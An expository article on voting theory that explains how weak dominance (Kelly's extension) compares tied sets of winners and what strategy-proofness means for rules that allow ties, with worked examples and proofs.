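# Strategy-proofness for voting rules that allow ties: comparing sets of winners by weak dominance

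## Why does a voting rule with ties need a way to compare sets of winners?

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by casting a ballot that misstates her preferences. To apply this definition, we need to know which results are better for her. If the rule always picks exactly one winner, her ranking of the candidates settles this. But many rules sometimes produce several tied winners, so we also need to know how she compares sets of candidates, and her ranking of single candidates leaves many of these comparisons undecided.

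Weak dominance is the most cautious of the common ways to compare sets of winners. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) trace it to a 1977 paper by Jerry Kelly in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*. A new set of winners counts as better only if the voter ranks every candidate in the new set at least as high as every candidate in the old set, and at least one candidate in the new set strictly above some candidate in the old set.

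### Ballots, profiles and rules

A ballot ranks the candidates from best to worst. It is strict if no two candidates share a place and weak if some may. The examples below use strict ballots, where abc means a first, b second and c third. A profile is the list of all voters' ballots. A voting rule assigns a nonempty set of winners to every possible profile. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls the winners tied when there is more than one. A rule is resolute if it returns exactly one winner in every profile, and non-resolute if at least one profile produces a tie.

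Six kinds of rule recur throughout the subject, and they can disagree sharply. Take nine voters and five candidates, with these ballots:

| 4 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| c | d | d |
| b | e | b |
| d | c | a |
| e | a | e |

| Rule | What it returns | Winners here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate or candidates with the most first places | a |
| Borda | The highest point total, where each of the m candidates gets m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0 | b |
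| Omninomination rule | Every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first | a, b, c |
| Pareto rule | Every candidate to whom the voters do not unanimously prefer some other candidate | a, b, c, d |
| Condorcet extensions (a whole family) | The Condorcet winner alone, whenever there is one | c |
| Top cycle | The smallest nonempty set of candidates each of whom beats every candidate outside it by majority | c |

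Plurality counts only first places, and a leads with four. The Borda totals are 24 for b, 23 for c, 19 for d, 18 for a and 6 for e. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority comparison. Here c is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 5 votes to 4 and each of the others by 6 to 3. The Pareto rule excludes only e, because all nine voters rank d above e.

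The top cycle is a Condorcet extension, so it can differ from other Condorcet extensions only when there is no Condorcet winner. The three ballots abc, bca and cab produce no Condorcet winner because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The top cycle then returns all three alternatives.

The rules in this list produce two different kinds of tie, which the theory treats alike. Under plurality or Borda, a tie occurs only when the highest totals happen to be equal, which is rare in a large electorate. The omninomination and Pareto rules routinely return several winners, so their outcomes look more like shortlists.

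### Why fair rules must sometimes tie

Resoluteness conflicts with two very modest fairness requirements, anonymity and neutrality. This conflict is the obstacle to studying only resolute rules, which would otherwise be convenient. Anonymity requires that the outcome depend only on which ballots the voters cast, not on who cast which. Neutrality requires that the rule treat candidates equally: if the candidates are renamed on every ballot, the winners are renamed accordingly and nothing else changes.

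With two voters and two candidates, no resolute rule can be both anonymous and neutral. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose one voter ranks a above b, the other ranks b above a, and a resolute rule picks a. If we swap the candidates' names on both ballots, neutrality requires the winner to be b. But the swap gives each voter the other's ballot, so anonymity requires the winner to still be a. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks b.

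The cycle abc, bca, cab works in the same way with three candidates. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the ballot abc becomes bca, bca becomes cab, and cab becomes abc, so we have the same three ballots as before. A fair outcome must therefore also stay the same under this renaming. The renaming changes every single winner and every pair (for example, {a, b} becomes {b, c}), so the only fair outcome is the full set {a, b, c}. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, calls the candidates in this profile "intrinsically symmetric", meaning that nothing in the ballots distinguishes one from another.

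Hervé Moulin found, and Xia restates, that an anonymous and neutral resolute rule fails to exist exactly when the number of candidates is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1 and allowing repeats. With two voters and three candidates, such a rule does exist, because no sum of 2s makes 3, but it sometimes has to elect a candidate whom both voters rank last. If the ballots are abc and bac, exchanging a and b leaves the pair of ballots unchanged, so the rule can elect neither a nor b and has to elect c.

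To exclude such results, one can add the Pareto condition, which says that a candidate never wins if all voters prefer the same other candidate. The conditions then conflict in more cases. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) gives Moulin's result in a chapter by William Zwicker. It says that no resolute rule meets all three conditions if any whole number from 2 up to the number of candidates divides the number of voters. Whether a suitable rule exists therefore depends on the exact turnout, which a voting method can hardly rely on. With 1,001 voters, which is 7 × 11 × 13, a suitable rule exists for up to six candidates. With 1,000 or 1,002 voters, none exists even for two candidates.

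Elections do have to end with one person in office, of course. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, accepts this as a sound practical requirement and locates the difficulty elsewhere, in the demand that the rule pick the one winner from the preferences alone. Something from outside the ballots has to finish the job, and the usual devices show where the unfairness or the chance comes in:

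- A fixed order of the candidates favours some of them over others. As *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) points out, a neutral rule combined with such an order need not remain neutral.
- A designated voter whose ranking breaks ties keeps neutrality and gives up anonymity.
- A lottery keeps both, at the price of an outcome that the ballots no longer determine.

Some election laws break ties by chance or by age. Officials broke a tie in the 2013 mayoral election in San Teodoro, in the Philippines, by tossing a coin. The French electoral code gives a tied seat to the older candidate, and according to Zwicker, this leads parties there to favour older candidates in some elections.

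### What a tied set stands for

The tied candidates are rivals for one post. The rule narrows the field, and a later step picks one of them. This reading matters because the same ranking of individuals can lead to different rankings of sets. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) go through the possibilities for someone who prefers x to y. If only one of the two will take the post and chance decides which, she will naturally rank {x} first, then {x, y}, then {y}. If x and y would serve together on a committee, {x, y} moves to the top if she thinks both of them useful and to the bottom if she thinks both harmful. If she would make the final choice from the set, {x, y} is just as good as {x}.

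Research on set-valued choice also covers other interpretations of the set. In *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026), for example, the set is itself the object of choice, and the outcome can contain two alternatives jointly. Brandt and Brill state the standard assumption for tied winners in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*. They assume that the candidates are mutually exclusive and that the procedure that finally selects one of them may be beyond the voter's control.

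### When has a voter gained?

Manipulation is simple to define for a resolute rule. Suppose the ballots in a profile are sincere. A voter can manipulate the rule at that profile if, with everyone else's ballot fixed, she can change her own ballot and elect someone she sincerely prefers to the original winner. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this at any profile. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, nearly all resolute rules fail to be strategy-proof in this sense when there are three or more candidates.

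The nine-voter profile contains an example, since Borda gives a single winner there both before and after a voter changes her ballot. One of the four voters with the ballot acbde prefers c to b, but b wins by 24 points to 23. If she moves b to the bottom and casts acdeb, b drops to 22 points, c still has 23, and c wins alone. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman. When a colleague pointed out this weakness, Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to Taylor (2005) in *An Introduction to Manipulability*.

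Suppose the same voter instead moves c to the top and casts cabde. Then b and c tie at 24 points. The definition for resolute rules does not cover this outcome, but she has clearly gained, because her sincere ballot would have made b the certain winner and now the winner is either b or c, whom she likes better.

A test that looks only at cases with a single winner before and after a voter changes her ballot would avoid such judgements, but it would wrongly count plurality as immune to manipulation by any one voter. If x is the sole plurality winner, a voter who prefers y does not have x in first place, so she cannot lower x's score. She can add at most one vote to y's score, which can bring y level with x but not past it. A single voter can therefore manipulate plurality only through ties, which the test leaves out. In the same handbook chapter, Zwicker calls it an inappropriate test for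 rules with ties.

So the theory has to compare sets, and most comparisons are harder than {b, c} against {b}. Suppose a voter ranks four candidates abcd and has to compare {a, d} with {b, c}. The first set could give her either her favourite or her least preferred candidate, while the second guarantees one of the two in between. An optimist, who looks only at the best member of each set, would choose {a, d}, and a pessimist, who looks only at the worst, would choose {b, c}. Both choices are consistent with the ranking abcd, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which set she prefers.

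Real rules readily produce such cases. In the nine-voter example, the top cycle returned c alone. Suppose one of the three voters with the ballot bdeca swaps her last two candidates and casts bdeac. Now a beats c by 5 to 4, while c still beats b and b still beats a. Since d also beats a, the top cycle, which is the smallest set whose members all beat everyone outside it, grows to {a, b, c, d}. By misreporting the order of her two least favoured candidates, this voter has exchanged her fourth choice for a tie among her first, second, fourth and fifth. Her true ranking does not determine whether that is a successful manipulation.

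Asking voters to rank the sets directly would be impractical, since four candidates form 15 nonempty sets and twenty form 1,048,575. Instead, we can derive a voter's comparison of sets from their ranking of candidates and an assumption about what happens after a tie. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018), in *Voting with Ties*, note that one has to specify both how the tie-break works and how much the voters know about it. They consider four cases: voters who know nothing about the tie-break, a chairman who breaks ties by a strict ranking that the voters do not know, a lottery with unknown probabilities, and an even-chance lottery. If voters did know a deterministic tie-break, the rule and the tie-break together would form a resolute rule, and the earlier definition would apply.

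A method that turns a voter's ranking of candidates into a ranking of sets of candidates is a set extension. The resulting ranking may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of sets in no order at all. With this notion the definition of manipulation carries over to all rules. Let f be a voting rule and E a set extension. Let R be a profile of sincere ballots, and let R′ be a profile that differs from R only in the ballot of one voter, i. Then:

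- Voter i manipulates f at R, relative to E, if f(R′) is strictly better than f(R) according to the ranking of sets that E derives from i's ballot in R.
- The rule f is strategy-proof relative to E if there are no such R, R′ and i.

The voter compares the two outcomes using the sincere ballot in R, and the ballot in R′ only changes the outcome. When both outcomes contain a single candidate, any reasonable extension of the voter's ranking to sets agrees with that ranking, so the definition reduces to the one for resolute rules.

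When a voting rule allows ties, whether it is strategy-proof depends on the extension E. A move between two sets that E leaves unordered does not count as manipulation, even if the voter in fact prefers the new set. Strategy-proofness is therefore easier to satisfy when E orders few pairs. Adding strict comparisons to E while keeping the existing ones can create manipulations but never removes any, so a rule that is strategy-proof under the richer extension is also strategy-proof under the sparser one. Conversely, a proof that a rule can be manipulated is strongest when E is sparse, because the claim that the voter gains then assumes very little beyond her ranking of the candidates.

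## What exactly does weak dominance say, and which sets can it compare?

Take one voter and her sincere ballot. Write x ≥ y if she ranks x at least as high as y, and x > y if she ranks x strictly higher. For two nonempty sets of candidates X and Y, X weakly dominates Y if

- x ≥ y for every x in X and every y in Y, and
- x > y for at least one x in X and at least one y in Y.

Brandt and colleagues use this form, which works for strict and weak ballots alike.

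The first condition holds for every pair of candidates if the voter's least preferred member of X is at least as high as her most preferred member of Y, so only that pair needs checking. With a strict ballot, X weakly dominates Y exactly when the two sets differ and the worst member of X is at least as high as the best member of Y. If the worst of X is strictly above the best of Y, the second condition holds. If the two are the same candidate z, then, because the sets differ, either X contains someone above z or Y contains someone below z, and the second condition holds again. With a weak ballot, the best member of X must also be strictly above the worst member of Y.

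In the Borda example, a voter with the ballot acbde turned a win for b into a tie between b and c. The worst member of {b, c} is b, which is also the best member of {b}, so the new set weakly dominates the old one and she has manipulated the rule. In the top-cycle example, where a voter with the ballot bdeca replaced {c} with {a, b, c, d}, neither set dominates the other. The new set does not dominate the old one because she ranks a below c, and the old set does not dominate the new one because she ranks c below b.

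### All the comparisons for three candidates

Three candidates form seven nonempty sets and therefore 21 pairs of distinct sets. In this table, for a voter with the ballot abc, "better" means the set on the left weakly dominates the set at the top, and a dash means neither dominates the other.

| | {a, b} | {b} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} | {b, c} | {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | better | better | better | better | better | better |
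| {a, b} | | better | – | – | better | better |
| {b} | | | – | – | better | better |
| {a, c} | | | | – | – | better |
| {a, b, c} | | | | | – | better |
| {b, c} | | | | | | better |

Weak dominance orders 14 of the pairs and leaves 7 unordered. Five of the sets form a chain from best to worst: {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c}. The other two, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, contain both the voter's favourite and her least preferred candidate. Both are worse than {a} and better than {c}, but weak dominance cannot compare them with any other set, including each other.

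Some of these gaps are easy to accept, because whether {a, c} is better than {b} depends on the voter's attitude to risk. Others are more surprising. Many people with this ballot would prefer {a, b} to {a, b, c}, which only adds their last choice. Weak dominance can't rank this pair because it compares every member of one set with every member of the other, and b in the first set is worse than a in the second. Two other extensions, named after Peter Fishburn and Peter Gärdenfors, rank some of the pairs that weak dominance cannot.

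### How many pairs can it compare in general?

For a strict ballot over m candidates, we can count the comparable pairs by the place k of the worst member of the better set X. X may also contain any of the k − 1 candidates above that member, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible sets X. The worse set Y can be any nonempty set of candidates from place k downwards, so there are 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 possible sets Y. Each k therefore gives 2ᵏ⁻¹(2ᵐ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) = 2ᵐ − 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs.

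Adding this up over k = 1, …, m gives m·2ᵐ − (2ᵐ − 1). The total includes m cases in which X and Y are the same single candidate, and we have to subtract them. What remains is

(m − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) comparable pairs.

There are (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1) pairs of distinct nonempty sets altogether, so the comparable share is (m − 1)/(2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1).

| Candidates | Pairs of distinct sets | Comparable pairs | Share |
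|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| 4 | 105 | 45 | 43% |
| 5 | 465 | 124 | 27% |
| 10 | 522,753 | 9,207 | 1.8% |

The share falls quickly because most sets drawn from a long ballot contain both a candidate near the top and one near the bottom. It doesn't measure how often real voters would be unable to compare two outcomes, because it weights every pair of sets equally. The low share matters little under plurality or Borda, where ties are rare in a large electorate, but it matters much more under rules that routinely return long shortlists.

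### Basic properties

Weak dominance is transitive. Suppose X weakly dominates Y and Y weakly dominates Z. For any y in Y, every x in X satisfies x ≥ y and every z in Z satisfies y ≥ z, so x ≥ z. Some x′ in X and y′ in Y also satisfy x′ > y′, and y′ ≥ z for every z in Z, so x′ > z. The argument also applies to weak ballots.

With a strict ballot over three or more candidates, the relation is incomplete, and a missing comparison does not mean indifference. For the ballot abc, {a, c} is not comparable to {b} or to {b, c}. If "not comparable" meant "equally good", {b} and {b, c} would both be as good as {a, c}, and therefore as good as each other, but {b} weakly dominates {b, c}.

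With strict ballots, two distinct sets are comparable only if they have at most one candidate in common. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) prove this in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*. If X weakly dominated Y and both contained v and w, the definition would require both v ≥ w and w ≥ v, which is impossible for two different candidates on a strict ballot. If X and Y share a single candidate, it must be the worst member of X and the best member of Y.

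It follows that if one of two comparable sets contains the other, the smaller set has only one candidate. It also follows that the sizes of two comparable sets add up to at most m + 1, so with five candidates, a four-way tie is comparable only with sets of one or two candidates.

With weak ballots, comparable sets can share more candidates. If a voter ranks a and b equally, with c below them, then {a, b} weakly dominates {a, b, c}, although the sets share two candidates.

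### One relation with several names, and one name for several relations

*Strategic Axioms*, part of the documentation for the voting software pref_voting, uses the name "weak-dominance" and cites Definition 2.1.1 of Alan Taylor's 2005 book on the mathematics of manipulation as its source. Most research papers call the relation Kelly's extension, after Jerry Kelly's *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness* (1977). Feldman's *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule* (1979) lists it first among seven ways to compare sets and reports that Kelly regarded it as a "clear" case of one set being better than another.

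The papers that use Kelly's name do not all define the same relation. One difference is the meaning of "at least as good". Brandt calls X at least as good as Y if x ≥ y for every x in X and every y in Y. Taken literally, with the ballot abc, {a, b} is not at least as good as itself, since b is ranked below a. Berzi and colleagues therefore add that every set is at least as good as itself. They study voters who are unsure how others will vote. Such a voter misreports only if the result is at least as good in every case she considers possible and better in at least one. Without the addition, a case in which misreporting does not change the result could stop her from misreporting. The addition does not change which sets are strictly better than which.

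A second difference does change the strict comparisons. Nehring (2000), in *Monotonicity implies generalized strategy-proofness for correspondences*, counts X as better than Y only if x > y for every x in X and every y in Y. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, call this all-strict version the Kelly extension, but Nehring credits Kelly with weak dominance and calls the resulting condition "weak strategy-proofness". Despite its name, this condition is the more demanding of the two in Nehring's paper, because more changes count as improvements under weak dominance and a rule therefore has more possible manipulations to avoid.

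For strict ballots, as Brandt notes, the two versions differ only in whether the sets may share a candidate. Forbidding a shared candidate reduces the number of comparable pairs for the ballot abc from 14 to 5. For instance, {a} and {a, b} can no longer be compared.

Nehring gives an example of a rule that passes the all-strict test and fails the other. Four voters have the ballots dacb, abcd, bcda and cdab, and the rule returns every candidate to whom no single rival is preferred by three or more voters. Here only c survives. If the first voter swaps her top two candidates and casts adcb, the result is {a, c}. She ranks a above c, so {a, c} weakly dominates {c}. But c could still be the final winner in both cases, so the all-strict version does not count this as an improvement. (In the example, these are the only two ballots the first voter may cast, because the rule can fail to return any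 winner if she may cast others.)

Whether a single voter can manipulate plurality depends on which version is used. With strict ballots, no single voter can manipulate it in the all-strict sense. If her favourite is already among the winners, no set lies entirely above the old one. If her favourite is not among them, switching her vote to another candidate y takes no votes away from the current winners. Either y was already one of them and now wins alone, or y had fewer votes and can at most tie with them. In both cases, the old and new sets share a candidate. But under weak dominance, a voter with the ballot abc can manipulate when b and c are tied ahead of a, by voting for b and making b the sole winner.

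"Weak dominance" also has an older and more common meaning in game theory, where one strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, a textbook glossary on voting, uses the term this way, with the choice of whom to vote for as its example of a strategy. Both meanings require "never worse and sometimes better", but the game-theoretic relation compares two possible ballots across everything the other voters might do, while the relation between sets compares two outcomes with the other ballots held fixed.

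### Two definitions of strategy-proofness

There are two natural ways to define strategy-proofness from a comparison of sets. The weak one is the definition already given, with weak dominance as the set extension. As before, R′ differs from R only in the ballot of voter i, whose ballot in R is sincere. We assume strict ballots.

- **Weak definition:** f(R′) never weakly dominates f(R). No lie yields a better set.
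- **Strong definition:** f(R) always either equals f(R′) or weakly dominates it. The truth yields a set at least as good as any lie would.

For resolute rules the two definitions agree because a strict ballot orders any two candidates, so if the lie does not elect someone better, the truth elects someone at least as good. Two sets of winners, however, may not be comparable, and only the weak definition allows a lie to produce a set that is not comparable to the truthful outcome.

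Suppose a voter's ballot is abc and her sincere vote leads to {a, c}. Under the weak definition, {a} is the only outcome that a lie must not produce. Under the strong definition, a lie may produce only {a, c} or {c}, which excludes the other five of the seven possible sets.

We can also see the difference by supposing that the voter has a complete ranking of all sets, and that we know only that it agrees with weak dominance wherever weak dominance compares two sets. The weak definition excludes lies that would help her under every such ranking, while the strong definition excludes lies that would help her under at least one. Brandt and Brill instead treat the incomplete relation as the voter's full preferences.

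A short argument with three voters and three candidates shows how demanding the strong definition is. As we have seen, an anonymous and neutral rule must return {a, b, c} in the profile abc, bca, cab.

Now suppose that one voter changes her ballot. According to her old ballot, the new outcome must be no better than {a, b, c}, so it is either the same set or her old last choice alone. But the definition also applies in the other direction, with the new ballot as the sincere one. If the outcome is now her old last choice alone, it must be at least as good as {a, b, c} according to the new ballot, which is possible only if that candidate is at the top of it. So the outcome stays {a, b, c} unless the voter moves her old last choice to first place. We can therefore make these changes one after another:

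1. The first voter changes abc to bac. Her old last choice, c, is not on top, so all three candidates still win.
2. The third voter changes cab to cba. Her old last choice, b, is not on top, so all three still win.
3. The third voter changes cba to bca. Her last choice just before this change was a, who is not on top, so all three still win.

The ballots are now bac, bca and bca. Every voter ranks b first, but the rule has to declare a three-way tie. Plurality, Borda, the omninomination and Pareto rules and every Condorcet extension would elect b alone here, so those of them that are anonymous and neutral fail the strong definition. Several of them satisfy the weak definition for strict ballots, and Brandt's examples include the omninomination rule, the Pareto rule and the top cycle.

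Zhou and Ching (2002), in *Multi-valued strategy-proof social choice rules*, prove two theorems in the style of Gibbard and Satterthwaite for a similarly demanding definition of strategy-proofness. According to Karmokar and colleagues, few rules satisfy it besides dictatorial rules and constant rules, which return the same set whatever the ballots are. Brandt and Brill call the definition "unusually strong".

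When a rule's outcomes can't be compared, the weak definition is easier to satisfy and the strong one is harder. In an extreme case given by Brandt, a rule always returns more than m/2 + 1 of the m candidates, so any two different outcomes overlap too much to be compared. With five candidates, a rule that always returns at least four satisfies the weak definition no matter how it chooses them, even if gaining support can make a candidate lose. The same rule violates the strong definition unless it returns the same set in every profile.

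The literature on weak dominance generally uses the weak definition, and this is what "Kelly-strategyproof" means in the papers by Brandt and his co-authors.

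## Why compare sets so cautiously, and what are the objections?

The main argument for weak dominance concerns a voter who knows which candidates are tied but not how the tie will be broken. One motivation in Lederer's (2023) *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* is that she can be sure a set X is at least as good as a set Y only if, under every tie-breaking procedure, she likes the winner chosen from X at least as much as the winner chosen from Y. Since the procedure could pick any member of either set, every member of X has to be at least as good as every member of Y.

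Weak dominance assumes more ignorance than not knowing the preferences of the person who breaks the tie. Suppose the voter's ballot is abc and a chair with a fixed strict ranking, unknown to her, will choose the winner. The chair's choice from {a, b, c} is either c or the same candidate the chair would choose from {a, b}, so she knows that {a, b} is at least as good for her as {a, b, c}. Weak dominance does not order this pair, because it allows for procedures that pick b from {a, b} and a from {a, b, c}. Fishburn's extension does order it, and Lederer presents the chair with an unknown ranking as a motivation for that extension.

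### All lotteries and all utility functions

We can also describe the voter's ignorance in terms of lotteries. Suppose a lottery picks the final winner, and the voter assigns each candidate a number, the candidate's utility, that measures how much she would like that candidate to win. The utilities fit her ballot if higher-ranked candidates have higher numbers. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the candidates' chances of winning. We consider only lotteries that give every tied candidate a positive chance. For strict ballots, the following holds:

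X weakly dominates Y exactly when, for every utility function that fits the ballot, every lottery on X that gives each member of X a positive probability has a higher expected utility than every lottery on Y that gives each member of Y a positive probability.

Brandt and colleagues state this equivalence and refer to work by Peter Gärdenfors from 1979. The proof is short.

Suppose first that X weakly dominates Y. Let w be the worst member of X and t the best member of Y, so that w ≥ t. Every lottery on X has an expected utility of at least u(w), and every lottery on Y has one of at most u(t). If w > t, the lottery on X is therefore strictly better. If w and t are the same candidate, then X contains someone above w or Y contains someone below t, because the sets differ. That candidate has a positive chance of winning, which raises the expected utility of the lottery on X above u(w) or lowers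 that of the lottery on Y below u(t), so the lottery on X is again strictly better.

Now suppose X does not weakly dominate Y. If the sets are equal, we can use the same lottery for both, so neither is better. If they differ, some y in Y is ranked above some x in X. Take a lottery on X that picks x with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other members of X, and a lottery on Y that does the same for y. (If x or y is the only member of its set, it wins for certain.) As ε shrinks, the expected utilities approach u(x) and u(y). Since u(y) is higher, the lottery on Y is better for a small enough ε.

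For example, let a, b and c have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. A lottery on {a, b} that picks b with probability 0.99 has an expected utility of 0.505. A lottery on {a, b, c} that picks a with probability 0.98 and b and c with probability 0.01 each has an expected utility of 0.985. This is why {a, b} does not weakly dominate {a, b, c}.

The second half of the proof works with any utility function that fits the ballot, so it doesn't matter whether we require the inequality for all such functions or for just one. The strength of the voter's preferences is therefore irrelevant. In *Group-Strategyproof Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, an early version of the paper on set-monotonicity, Brandt likewise notes that for Gärdenfors's result it doesn't matter whether voters can assign utilities to the candidates at all.

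The requirement that every tied candidate has a positive chance matters because, without it, a lottery on a set could put all the weight on a single candidate. X would then be better than Y for all lotteries only if every member of X were strictly above every member of Y, which is Nehring's all-strict version of the relation.

In the Borda example, a voter with the ballot acbde turned a win for b into a tie between b and c. She gains even if c has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning the tie-break, and however slightly she prefers c to b. Her attitude to risk is also irrelevant, because she cannot end up with anyone worse than b.

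### Why impossibility theorems are strong and possibility theorems weak

An impossibility theorem shows that no rule with certain properties is strategy-proof. If it holds under weak dominance, it also holds under any richer set extension, because adding comparisons never removes a manipulation. For example, five of the seven ways to compare sets produce tests that Feldman can order by strength. Weak dominance gives the weakest test, so a rule that fails it also fails the other four.

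Optimists and pessimists are outside this order because each ignores part of a set. An optimist with the ballot abc sees a gain in moving from {b} to {a, b}, but a pessimist does not, since b is the worst member of both sets. In general, if one set weakly dominates another under a strict ballot, the optimist or the pessimist (or both) sees a gain in moving to the dominating set, and neither sees a loss. A rule that neither can manipulate therefore also passes the weak-dominance test.

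Some impossibility proofs need only part of weak dominance. In their paper on indecisiveness, Brandt and colleagues mainly use two kinds of manipulation. Either the sincere outcome contains only candidates the voter ranks last, or the lie produces an outcome containing only candidates she ranks first. With a strict ballot over five candidates, these cases cover 59 of the 124 comparable pairs. Presumably any voter would see the benefit of lying in them.

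When a theorem assumes so little about voters, its other conditions are the natural ones to question, as Kelly concluded in 1977. Kelly and Salvador Barberà had independently shown that a rule is either trivial or open to manipulation if a single collective preference relation, with a transitive strict part, explains all its choices. Kelly suggested, as quoted by Brandt, that such a theorem might be "part of a critique of the regularity [rationalizability] conditions" rather than proof that reasonable strategy-proof rules are impossible. Barberà left open whether rules without such a relation could do better, and Brandt later showed that some can.

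The cautious comparison weakens possibility theorems, which establish that some rule is strategy-proof. For instance, the top cycle is strategy-proof under weak dominance when ballots are strict. But we have seen a voter with the ballot bdeca replace {c}, her fourth choice, with {a, b, c, d}. She is worse off only if the tie-break picks a. If her utilities are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from top to bottom and she expects an even-chance lottery to break the tie, her expected utility rises from 1 to 2. The theorem is still true, but it gives us no reason to expect her to vote sincerely.

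In the early version of the set-monotonicity paper, Brandt acknowledges that earlier authors had used weak dominance mainly for impossibility theorems, and that its interpretation in positive results is "more debatable". Brandt is more confident in the later version, calling the assumptions minimal "yet reasonable enough to motivate meaningful positive results". Brandt and colleagues find this notion of strategy-proofness compelling partly because it is weak enough to allow such results. That is a good reason for theorists to study it, but it is not evidence about how voters compare sets.

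The definition of manipulation assumes that a voter knows far more about the other ballots than about the tie-break. As Berzi and colleagues point out, a lie counts as manipulation if it works against one exact combination of other ballots, although a real voter can rarely know that combination. This makes the test harder for a rule to pass, while assuming ignorance about the tie-break makes it easier. A rule that passes is therefore safe even from a voter who knows all the other ballots, but perhaps not from one who has a rough idea of how the tie-break works.

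### Voters often do know something about the tie-break

The most direct objection is that voters usually know something about how a tie will be broken. Brandt and Lederer give several American examples in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*. A lottery decides some tied state elections, the Vice President breaks ties in the Senate, and the House of Representatives chooses among the top three presidential candidates if none has an absolute majority. Voters may know that a lottery gives each tied candidate the same chance, and they can often guess which side a politician will favor.

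This objection matters little for impossibility theorems, because a lie that produces a weakly dominant set helps a voter whatever her beliefs about the tie-break, as long as she gives each tied candidate some chance of winning. The objection is serious for possibility theorems, since a voter with beliefs about the tie-break may expect to gain by lying in many cases where weak dominance doesn't rank the two sets.

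One response is to design a tie-break that gives voters no sensible way to assign probabilities to the possible winners. Brandt imagines an independent chairman or a black box that chooses winners in a way that "prohibits a meaningful prior distribution". A fair lottery would not be enough, since its probabilities are public. Brandt considers distributed protocols and computational selection devices promising, but leaves open whether anyone can build such a device. A voter who assigns probabilities to everything she is unsure about would presumably assign some to the black box as well.

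The strength of a strategy-proofness result depends on whether the voter has beliefs about how ties are broken. If she has none, the incomplete ordering may be all the preferences over sets she has, and a strategy-proof rule gives her no reason to lie. But if she has beliefs and utilities that the theorist doesn't know, the result shows only that no lie is certain to help her, given what her ballot reveals. Any lie carries some risk or brings no gain under some beliefs that fit her ballot. The second case seems to fit most elections better, and in that case a possibility theorem offers a real but modest guarantee.

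### Most pairs of sets remain unordered

Berzi and colleagues call weak dominance "far from being complete", and the share of pairs of sets it orders shrinks quickly as the number of candidates grows. A rule can therefore count as strategy-proof largely because weak dominance doesn't rank the set of winners a voter gets by voting honestly against the sets they could get by misreporting their preferences.

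Its defenders can reply that filling the gaps requires assumptions that may be false. Brandt and Lederer criticise several well-known impossibility theorems on these grounds, since possibly no voter has the preferences over sets that the theorems assume. They all assume that a voter with the ballot abc will lie to change the outcome from {a, c} to {b}. She might well do so if she likes b almost as much as a, but not if she likes b only slightly more than c.

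This reply is convincing for {a, c} and {b}, where sensible people can disagree, but less so for {a, b} and {a, b, c}. To prefer the larger set there, the voter must expect that adding c will shift the tie-break from b towards a, and few real tie-breaks work like that. Fishburn's extension is attractive because it orders some of these easier cases. But Brandt notes that the main positive result about weak dominance does not carry over to this extension, even though the extension adds only a modest number of comparisons.

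According to Brandt, Barberà used an extension even weaker than weak dominance in 1977. Feldman reports that the crucial comparisons for both Kelly and Barberà were the simplest ones involving a tie: if a voter prefers x to y, then {x} is better than {x, y}, and {x, y} is better than {y}. These comparisons are easy to accept if x and y are competing for one post and either could win the tie-break.

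### A rule can pass by returning many winners

For strict ballots, a rule that always returns more than m/2 + 1 of the m candidates passes because no two of its outcomes are comparable. Even more than (m + 1)/2 candidates is enough, since the sizes of two comparable sets add up to at most m + 1. With four candidates, any rule that always returns at least three of them passes.

Such a rule can be absurd. For example, with five candidates, one such rule eliminates the candidate ranked first by the most voters and declares the other four winners. If several candidates tie for the most first places, all five win. If every voter ranks the same candidate first, that candidate is the only one who loses.

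This rule is also easy to exploit. Take the ballots abcde, adbce and ecbad. Since a has two first places, the winners are {b, c, d, e}. If the first voter casts eabcd instead, e has two first places and the winners are {a, b, c, d}. Her favourite has replaced her last choice among the winners, which an optimist, a pessimist and a voter who expects an even-chance lottery would all call a gain. It is not a gain under weak dominance, because b, c and d are in both sets.

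Brandt uses the general observation to explain why strategy-proofness under weak dominance seems to have no natural necessary conditions when ballots are strict. A rule can be strategy-proof in this sense and still violate any reasonable form of monotonicity, the idea that more support should not hurt a candidate. Meeting this standard therefore does not show that a rule responds sensibly to the ballots.

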